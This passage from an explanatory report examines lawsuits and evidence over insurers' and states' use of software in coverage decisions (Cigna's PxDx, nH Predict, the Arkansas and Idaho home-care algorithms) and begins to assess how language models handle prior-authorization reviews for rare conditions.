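Cigna (2023) responded in a press release on July 27, 2023, saying that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It stressed that nobody is denied care through PxDx, because the review takes place after treatment. It also said that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, since providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for the unpaid amount.

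Cigna also says in its fact sheet that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims PxDx reviews and accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, PxDx reviewed about 5 million claims in those two months. These figures make PxDx look less like a system for denying claims, but former Cigna executive Ron Howrigon told ProPublica that the company had paid all these claims before PxDx existed.

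The 94 percent figure is also an average over all patients. If rare diagnoses made up 1 percent of the claims and PxDx rejected every one, Cigna could still pay 94 percent of claims automatically. Cigna has not published approval rates by diagnosis, which would be the most useful figures for judging how PxDx treats patients with rare conditions.

Cigna also compares PxDx to the checks Medicare makes, and argues that its own system is more generous because a Cigna medical director reviews mismatches and is available to discuss them with the treating doctor. ProPublica draws the opposite contrast, reporting that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject them on medical grounds.

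The company says PxDx is "simple sorting technology," not artificial intelligence, machine learning or even an algorithm. The company is probably right about AI, since nothing in the published descriptions suggests that PxDx learns from data. But PxDx checks a code against a list and acts on the result, which makes it an algorithm in the usual sense and fits CMS's description of one, though the label makes little difference to a patient whose diagnosis is missing from the list.

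### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

On July 24, 2023, four months after ProPublica's article, two Cigna members filed a proposed class action against the company in federal court in California. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) identified the central question as whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires. According to Medical Economics (2023), Cigna had refused to pay for a vitamin D test for one plaintiff and an ultrasound for the other, and had rejected both appeals. Cigna said at the time that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected either of them.

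By June 2024 the complaint had six named plaintiffs and three claims. The plaintiffs wanted Cigna to pay the benefits it had denied. They also alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the duty under federal law to run an employer's health plan according to its terms and in its members' interests, and that it had engaged in unfair competition under California law. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case.

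In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to coverage (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He allowed three plaintiffs to continue with the fiduciary claim and two of those three to continue with the California claim.

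Drozd's reasoning on the fiduciary claim matters most for the use of software. The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Drozd disagreed, writing that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of PxDx was true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

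He did make one finding of fact, in Cigna's favor. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends a special letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that it had sent no such letter about the claims of three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, and Drozd concluded that PxDx had not reviewed those claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose ultrasound led to the case named after her. Another, Amanda Bredlow, had received a denial because the procedure code was "missing or invalid."

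The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and Cigna answered it in May 2025. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on some claims from two of the three remaining plaintiffs, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, and then denying some of the services, including drug tests. It did not admit this for the third, Samantha Dababneh. Later that month, both sides summarized their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The table shows where they disagree and what the court has decided.

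| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What Cigna says in court | What the court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did PxDx review the plaintiffs' claims? | Yes, for all six | Yes, for some claims from Rentsch and Abbas | No, for Kisting-Leung, Bredlow and Cristina Thornhill |
| Who decides to deny a claim? | The algorithm, with doctors approving denials in batches | A medical director, after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information | Nothing yet, but the plaintiffs' version would breach the plan's terms |
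| How long does a review take? | 1.2 seconds on average | That figure is inaccurate | Nothing yet |
| Should Cigna have paid? | Yes | No | Nothing yet |

Even if Cigna's doctors study every claim as carefully as the company says, they start with much the same information as the software: a diagnosis code and a policy. A doctor who sees only "other disorders of autonomic nervous system" cannot tell that the patient has a rare autoimmune disease. Cigna says that its medical directors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the test was necessary, but the patient and the clinic have to send it.

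The case may not show how often PxDx denials are medically wrong. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, and the plaintiffs could win them without showing that any particular test was necessary. None of the court filings describes a plaintiff as having a rare disease.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that month, lists only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. The two sides are sharing witnesses and evidence with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class, with written arguments on that request finishing in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

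## What do the nH Predict lawsuits show about patients who recover slowly?

Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long people will stay in nursing facilities. They allege that the insurers put these estimates ahead of doctors' judgment and stopped paying while patients still needed care. The lawsuits have shown much about how UnitedHealth uses the tool, but almost nothing about how accurate it is for people who recover slowly. They may never show this, because the courts are mainly asking who made the coverage decisions.

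### How nH Predict works

The tool belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for Medicare Advantage plans. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020. Humana has also been a client.

The plaintiffs in the Humana case say nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar past patients, according to the court's summary in *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky). Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the comparison draws on a database of about six million patients.

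According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates the length of a patient's stay, how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will need, how likely they are to return to the hospital and how much help they will need afterward. Its data come only from skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or therapy. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with more intensive needs.

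### Who decides when coverage ends?

UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to deny care, and cites sworn declarations that describe the following process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who applies Medicare's criteria to that patient without relying on nH Predict.

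Coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023. They still use it to plan for patients going home, for example by ordering safety equipment in time, and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility.

A tool that only helps choose review dates can still affect who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. Most patients with that estimate may be nearly ready to leave by then. A patient who recovers slowly may still need weeks of therapy, and may look like someone who has stopped improving. A careful reviewer would extend the stay, and UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment. But even if doctors make every denial, as the company says, the tool could influence which patients they review and when.

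The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did not let employees depart from the tool's estimates and disciplined or fired those who did. Potter, citing a 2023 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for that year of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the plaintiffs' allegations about discipline.

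It is unclear how naviHealth measured the target. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients than as a limit for each one. Even an average would put pressure on staff. If a coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in all, the target allows 10 extra days. One patient who needs 40 days would use 20 extra days, and the coordinator would miss the target unless other patients left early.

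### Two patients with broken legs

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that Lokken entered the hospital in May and received physical therapy in early July, so he was still in therapy at least a month after his injury. It also admits that he appealed the denial of coverage and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. The company denies that it handed the decision to nH Predict.

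JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old from Minnesota, broke her leg in a fall at home. Her doctor told her to stay off her feet for at least six weeks. She says Humana stopped paying after two weeks, according to Law Commentary's *Class Action Lawsuit Accuses Humana of Using Faulty Algorithm to Deny Claims*.

Neither patient had a rare injury, but Barrows was unusual because her doctor's instructions delayed her rehabilitation. Many older people with a broken leg start walking again soon after surgery, and an estimate based on them would be too short for someone who has to wait six weeks. Her chart showed the reason for the delay. The inputs that the plaintiffs describe do not include such instructions, though a measure of physical function might capture some of their effect. Neither Barrows's estimate nor Lokken's is public, so we can't tell whether either insurer stopped paying on the day the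 tool predicted.

A slow recovery does not by itself entitle a patient to more coverage. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. Someone waiting for a bone to heal may mostly need help with washing and dressing, which does not meet that requirement on its own. A doctor who did not use nH Predict might also have ended Barrows's coverage, and an independent clinician would have to read her records to judge whether ending it was right.

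The other patients' cases raise the same difficulty. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed in the UnitedHealth case, lists ten stays, involving seven patients, in which the company ended coverage after roughly 8 to 19 days. Four of the stays were Frank Perry's. An eighth patient, William Hull, alleges that UnitedHealth refused to cover any post-acute care. UnitedHealth disputes some of the details, and says its records show that it approved a rehabilitation stay that Perry's side says it refused.

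The plaintiffs argue that such similar experiences suggest the tool was responsible. But lawyers choose plaintiffs whose stories support the case, and ten stays of similar length could also reflect Medicare's criteria. Comparing the date of each denial with the date nH Predict predicted would be more revealing. If the dates matched in stay after stay, however well the patient was doing, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger.

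Elderly plaintiffs may also die before their case is resolved. Hull's executors asked to take his place in July 2026 (*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026), and estates now represent five of the eight patients.

### Longer stays mean more reviews

Sharon Merkley, a plaintiff in the Humana case, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times in 30 days, even though she kept winning her appeals. She says Humana denied her care five more times after another hospital stay.

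Patients who recover slowly face more reviews, so they have more chances to lose coverage by mistake. Suppose an insurer reviews each stay once a week and wrongly ends coverage in 5 percent of reviews. If the errors are independent, a patient who has two reviews has a 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 percent risk of wrongly losing coverage. For a patient who has ten reviews, the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent. This gap arises even though the reviewers are equally accurate for both patients, and it would arise even if the insurer used no software.

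### Did nH Predict cause more denials?

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care. The plaintiffs quote its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022.

The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but there are several reasons why it doesn't show that nH Predict was the cause:

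- UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software. Stricter reviewers could have raised the denial rate without any help from the tool.
- Both arrived in July 2019, so half of the "before" year was already "after."
- The rate covers all post-acute care, including types for which UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict.
- The pandemic changed which patients went to nursing facilities. If doctors requested more care for patients who didn't meet Medicare's criteria, denials would have risen under the old rules too.

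The figures also appear to count requests for prior authorization, whereas most of the plaintiffs complain about stays that UnitedHealth cut short.

A better test would compare how much denials rose for nursing facilities and for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. naviHealth handles prior authorization for both, but UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only for nursing facilities. If denials rose equally for both, the tool was probably not the main cause. If they rose much more for nursing facilities, the tool would be a more likely cause, but the comparison would not show how many of the extra denials were wrong. The complaint's widely quoted "90 percent error rate" does not show this either, because it counts only denials that patients appealed.

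### What remains of the UnitedHealth case

The families filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act preempts them, meaning it overrides state law on matters it regulates. He let two claims continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

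These claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide whether the company had kept this promise without ruling on what Medicare should cover. He later clarified that the plaintiffs can sue only over breaches of the plan documents. As in the Cigna case, the dispute is now about how the insurer reached its decisions.

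The outcome may therefore show little about the tool's accuracy, because it could depend on whether the company's doctors made every decision themselves or the tool made them. UnitedHealth could win on that question even if nH Predict's estimates were far too short for slow-recovering patients, and could lose even if the estimates were excellent.

### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The narrow claims also limit what evidence the plaintiffs can get. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on their document requests on March 9, 2026 (*Order*, 2026). The table gives the main rulings.

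| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, what it was for and how staff used it, plus the names of its developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Coverage policies | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since 2017 | Documents on other types of facility, and on compliance with general standards of medical practice |
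| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The company's overall value and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and doctors who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Government investigations of AI in post-acute claims, and its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

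UnitedHealth said it could not meet the original March 30 deadline, and Elkins gave it another month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

Elkins was not persuaded that the data and code were relevant to a claim about who made the decisions. That is a reasonable reading of the contract claims, but the tool is much harder to test on unusual patients without the data and code. An expert with a working copy of nH Predict could enter two invented patients who differ in one detail, such as a second illness, and see whether the estimate changed. An expert with the underlying data could count how many of the six million past patients had a particular rare disease. The medical guidelines might also show whether the tool makes any allowance for slow recovery.

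The lawsuits could still reveal some evidence about nH Predict's accuracy. UnitedHealth has to produce documents that analyze the tool, and these may include the company's own tests. It has also offered claims data for the people the plaintiffs want to represent, along with a sample of their records. If the records contain enough of nH Predict's estimates, experts could compare them with actual stays and calculate error rates for different kinds of patient without seeing the code.

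But actual stays are a poor measure of how long patients needed to stay. Suppose a patient needs 40 days and nH Predict's estimate is 20. The insurer stops paying on day 20, and the patient goes home the next day. The recorded stay is 21 days, so the estimate looks wrong by one day when it was 20 days too short. If naviHealth then added this stay to the database, future estimates would also be shorter. To detect errors like this, researchers would have to find out what happened to patients after they left, including whether they fell or returned to the hospital. They could also look at similar patients in original Medicare, where no private insurer could have cut the stay short.

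### A dispute over premiums

In August 2026, the two sides argued about what the plaintiffs could recover if they won. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a plan in which medical staff would make the decisions and got a less valuable one that used nH Predict instead.

In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked the court to let it add a filed-rate doctrine defense. Under this doctrine, courts generally can't award damages that would effectively change a price a company filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS that are used to set their premiums, so UnitedHealth could argue that a refund would effectively change a filed price.

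The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised the defense far too late. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they pointed out that they had raised the overpayment theory in their original complaint almost three years earlier. They also said that if they had known about the defense, they would have looked for different evidence, such as evidence of whether UnitedHealth had told regulators about its practices. On September 1, Elkins allowed the company to raise the defense, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but she has not decided whether it is valid.

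Individual patients' needs matter even less under the overpayment theory. Two members who paid the same premium might be owed the same refund, even if one went home after a week and the other lost coverage in the middle of a long recovery. The plaintiffs have also proposed other ways to calculate damages, based on the harm from the alleged breaches.

The next major step is class certification, in which the court decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage members who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The plaintiffs need to show that these members' claims have enough in common, so they have good reason to emphasize a single process that applied to everyone more than evidence that the tool failed one unusual patient in a particular way.

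*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the certification motion and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those two dates may have moved, because when Elkins later allowed the new defense, she gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

### Barrows v. Humana

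Barrows and another patient sued Humana in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. The amended *Class Action Complaint* (2024) has five plaintiffs and alleges that Humana uses nH Predict to override the doctors treating its members, even though it knows the predictions are highly inaccurate. Humana calls this false and says in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that its doctors make every decision to deny post-acute care, based only on Medicare's criteria and each patient's circumstances.

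In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings largely followed Tunheim's reasoning but let more of the claims against Humana continue. Besides the two contract claims, the plaintiffs can argue that Humana unjustly kept premiums for a service it did not provide and committed fraud by not telling members about the tool. Like the judge in the Cigna case, Jennings ruled before hearing the evidence, and she did not decide how Humana used nH Predict or whether the tool's estimates were accurate.

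The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to ask for class certification. Humana's response is due on January 13, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on April 13. The court will set the rest of the schedule, including any trial date, after it rules on certification.

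## What happened when states let algorithms set home-care hours?

The patients suing over nH Predict cannot examine its code or data. In two older Medicaid cases, in Arkansas and Idaho, lawyers were able to examine how the tools worked, and they found specific errors that affected disabled people. Both states used software to decide how much help people would get at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. Arkansas used fixed rules and Idaho used a formula based on past records, so neither tool was a modern AI system.

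### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of care a disabled person needed, up to 56 a week. The state then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). It worked in three steps:

1. A nurse asked the person 286 questions, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021).
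2. Software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into a category, following a kind of flow chart.
3. The person received the number of hours that the state had fixed for that category. The nurse could not change it.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reported that, for some people, scoring a three instead of a four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours of home care a month. Two nurses could easily differ by one point on the same person. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who challenged the system, said he saw wildly different scores for people whose condition had not changed. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, said studies suggest this rarely happens.

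Fixed hours are a particular problem for people with unusual needs. A need that none of the 60 items captures cannot affect the result, however much of an aide's time it takes each day. Previously, a nurse could have added hours for it. Fries told Lecher that he recommends letting staff adjust the results and phasing in cuts, and that Arkansas ignored his advice.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022), almost half of the people in the program lost hours. Officials said that many others gained hours. Not all of the cuts were mistakes, since some nurses may have been too generous, but some came from errors in the software.

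### The errors with diabetes and cerebral palsy

De Liban sued in federal court in 2016 for two clients, including an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. While questioning Fries in court, De Liban asked him to work out the right category from a person's assessment. Fries looked at Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours.

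The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19 percent of the people in the program. The Associated Press (2018) put the program's size at about 8,000, so roughly 1,500 people may have been hurt. Fries did not consider the omission an error and pointed out that New York used the same version. But in his own report to the state, he called the more widely used version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas.

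The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Its president acknowledged the mistake. Most people in the program did not have cerebral palsy, so the error would have been hard to spot in overall results.

The assessment questions caused other problems. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The Guardian describes a double amputee, perhaps the same man, whose record showed no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Both answers were defensible if you took the questions literally, but either could have lowered the person's score.

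Appeals exposed little of this. At one point, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. An appeal could check whether the nurse had recorded someone's answers correctly, but nobody would have known to ask whether the software had left out diabetes. In internal emails, state officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. One official eventually argued for compensating them.

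### What the Arkansas courts decided

The Arkansas rulings concerned how the state introduced the tool and told people about cuts, not how many hours anyone needed. In November 2016, the federal judge in Jacobs's case found the state's notices inadequate and ordered it to explain each reduction clearly. The state rewrote its notices and resumed the cuts.

Seven people then sued in state court. They alleged that RUGs had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They argued that the state had not properly told the public it was replacing nurses' judgment with an algorithm. In February 2017, a judge temporarily stopped the state from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours.

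The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court agreed that the cuts were causing harm that money could not repair, such as missed meals, soiled clothing and a higher risk of falls. In May 2018, the trial judge barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The judge also blocked the state's attempt to use an emergency rule.

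Arkansas defended the algorithm as more consistent than nurses, whose decisions it said were open to favoritism. People who lost hours replied that the state had no evidence of such bias. The federal government sided with the state on this point. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that CMS approved the home-care program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that after the May 2018 ruling, a CMS official told the state it could not go back to letting nurses set the hours.

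Fries offered a different defense. He said the algorithm was meant to divide whatever money the state provides as fairly as possible, not to calculate how much care people need, and that the state decides how much to provide. This reasonably answers the complaint that all the categories get too few hours, but it doesn't excuse the cerebral palsy error, which gave people a smaller share than they were due under the algorithm's own rules.

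In January 2019, Arkansas replaced RUGs with another algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment. Nurses from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, question people at home, and software uses the answers to place them in tiers that determine eligibility. Lawyers for people in the program say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30 percent of participants ineligible for any care.

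Three of them sued in *Elder v. Gillespie*. Each had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. After the new assessments, the state reduced the hours of two and ended Ginger Elder's care. All three had asked to keep their care until their appeals were heard, as Medicaid rules allow, but they went without it for two or three months. The state conceded this and called it a mistake.

In December 2022, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the case to continue, including claims against individual officials. At that stage, the court had to assume the allegations were true. The state later settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals, according to the lawyers.

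Elder's case suggests that the new tool also made errors. In 2020, the state withdrew its decision and gave her about 30 hours a week, according to the complaint as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (2021). That is nearly what she had before the tool found her ineligible. The summary does not explain why the state withdrew the decision.

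### How Idaho calculated a budget

Idaho's tool set a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded what help the person needed, and a spreadsheet added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–2012 began like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | $24,476.75 |
| Adjustment for age | −$3,190.68 |
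| Adjustment for living situation | +$8,881.87 |
| Running total | $30,167.94 |

The spreadsheet made further adjustments to reach her final budget. A formula that adds a separate amount for each need can go wrong when needs interact. Someone who has seizures and also cannot balance may need an aide nearby all day, which could cost far more than the two separate amounts combined.

In July 2011, Idaho changed the formula, and many budgets fell, some by as much as 42 percent. The state's notices gave the new amount but did not explain the reduction. When people asked how the state had calculated it, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*).

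### Why the court found Idaho's formula unreliable

Judge B. Lynn Winmill traced the formula's data problems in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). Idaho had started with records from 2009 and 2010 but lost most of them.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Initial records | 3,512 |
| Discarded as plainly wrong | About 1,300 |
| Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems | 643 |
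| Incomplete or unbelievable information, such as a $24 million budget | More than 18% of the rest |
| Obviously incomplete totals for paid claims | 243 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Actually used to build the formula | 733 |

Idaho therefore built the formula from 21 percent of its original records. (The court wrote that 66 percent went unused, but that figure is correct only as a share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.) The state did not find out at the time why the software had rejected 265 of the loaded records. A later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data.

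The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. That may be true for the average participant, but a condition that affects 1 participant in 500 would appear only once or twice in 733 records. One region of the state was also substantially underrepresented, so the missing records were not a random selection. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

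Idaho's own staff estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The state responded that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill was not persuaded and wrote that "averages do not negate specifics."

Idaho had once let staff reconsider the formula's results, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. The people who sought a review presumably had the most obvious shortfalls, so the error rate across all budgets was probably lower. Idaho could have checked how many budgets were too small but never had. One manager testified that the state had intended to test the formula regularly and stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

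Because the formula was so unreliable, people needed a good way to challenge it, but Idaho's appeals process was poor. People had to show that they needed a larger budget for their "health and safety," which the state had not defined. If the first reviewer refused, the state did not say why. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. Idaho also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because its publisher feared it would be copied, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

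Winmill ruled that the formula and the appeals process violated the constitutional right to fair procedure. He also rejected the state's latest draft notice, because an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how. He gave Idaho 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the formula, defining "health and safety," making the scoring booklet available, and finding a suitable helper for everyone who appealed. But he agreed that Idaho could consider its limited funds, and refused to rule that every budget cut put people at serious risk of having to enter an institution.

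### Why openness made the errors findable

People could see from their notices that they had lost care, but not whether the software had made a mistake. To find that out, someone needed access to the rules, the data or the state's own tests. Fries used the rules to work out Jacobs's category himself. Idaho's data showed how few records the state had used, and its staff testified that they expected the formula to fail hundreds of people.

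Both states disclosed this information only after people sued. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered the diabetes and cerebral palsy errors during the litigation. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) reports that the court ordered Idaho to release its formula within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit. The ACLU then spent about $50,000 to have the tool tested. Its lawyer, Richard Eppink, asked one official after another how the formula worked, and each said somebody else would know.

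Fries argued that the public doesn't need to understand a complicated algorithm, and compared it to his washing machine. Eppink thought a system was not doing its job if it was too complex for the people it affected to understand. The Arkansas case supports a middle position. Jacobs needed someone who could check the flow chart for her, though she did not have to follow it herself. The state's staff had missed the error.

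These tools were also relatively easy to check. The Arkansas algorithm fills about 20 printed pages, and an expert can follow it by hand. That would be much harder with a predictive model trained on millions of records, even if a court ordered the company to disclose it.

### Idaho still has no replacement

Idaho settled the case and promised a new budget tool, which it aimed to finish by 2019. It chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, but the publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that the state could not withhold the manual from people during the process, especially during appeals. The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to look for a different tool.

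In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. Judge Winmill called it a close decision, because Idaho had made serious efforts and nobody seemed to have foreseen the dispute over the manual. But the state had delayed the new tool to avoid running two assessments side by side, without asking him for more time. He ordered Idaho to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for another year of monitoring. A court-appointed expert is helping to choose a replacement.

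The Idaho Legislature's January 2026 memo, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, says the health department has had to go "back to square one." In the meantime, Idaho has promised to keep each person's budget at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects people from wrongful cuts but doesn't guarantee that their budgets will cover new needs.

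The delay has also affected the companies that provide the care. According to Daily Fly's *Idaho governor approves $22M in Medicaid disability budget cuts*, Idaho approved about $22 million in cuts to disability services in 2026 by scaling back raises for providers. The legislature had approved the raises in 2022, partly to support the new budget tool. Lawmakers behind the cuts say providers will still earn 33 percent more than they did four years ago.

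## How well do language models judge coverage for rare conditions?

The tools in Arkansas and Idaho could only use the answers to a fixed set of questions. A language model can process a patient's whole file, so in principle it could identify a need that the questions missed. In tests from 2026, models usually applied coverage criteria correctly when they had all the facts, but they often approved requests when a required fact was missing. None of the coverage tests described below compares rare conditions with common ones.

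### How a model reviews a request

Suppose a geneticist asks an insurer to cover exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of a patient's genes, for a four-year-old with seizures and delayed speech. A review by a language model typically has four steps:

1. **Extract the facts.** The model reads the file and lists the relevant details, such as the child's symptoms and earlier genetic tests.
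2. **Find the policy.** Software searches the insurer's documents for the coverage criteria for exome sequencing.
3. **Compare the two.** The model checks whether the facts meet each criterion.
4. **Draft a recommendation.** The model recommends approving the request or sending it to a person, and gives reasons.

Selvaraj and colleagues describe patient records that are hundreds of pages long, often faxed or scanned, and guidelines that are dozens of pages long.

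Small error rates compound over four steps. If each step is correct 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are correct in 81 percent of reviews. If a rare condition lowers accuracy to 80 percent per step, that share falls to 41 percent.

### How a rare case can break each step

A model may not be given the most important part of a patient's record. *RESCUE* describes a system that searches hospital records for patients who may need exome or genome sequencing. It reads up to ten notes per patient and gives priority to notes that contain words such as "genetic" or "chromosome." This saves money, but the best clue to a rare disease could be in an eye doctor's note that contains none of those words. Models may also misunderstand what they read. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' performance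 drops most on the rarest and most ambiguous medical terms.

The policy search can fail if the disease has no code or a new name. The system in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) finds policies partly by looking for exact matches to codes and policy terms. It may return a policy for a similar disease. If the insurer has no policy for the treatment, a reviewer has to use the plan's general definition of medical necessity. A model might instead apply the closest policy it found, or treat the lack of a policy as a reason not to approve. Selvaraj and colleagues' test doesn't show how their software handles requests that no policy covers, because every request in it fell under one of 27 guidelines.

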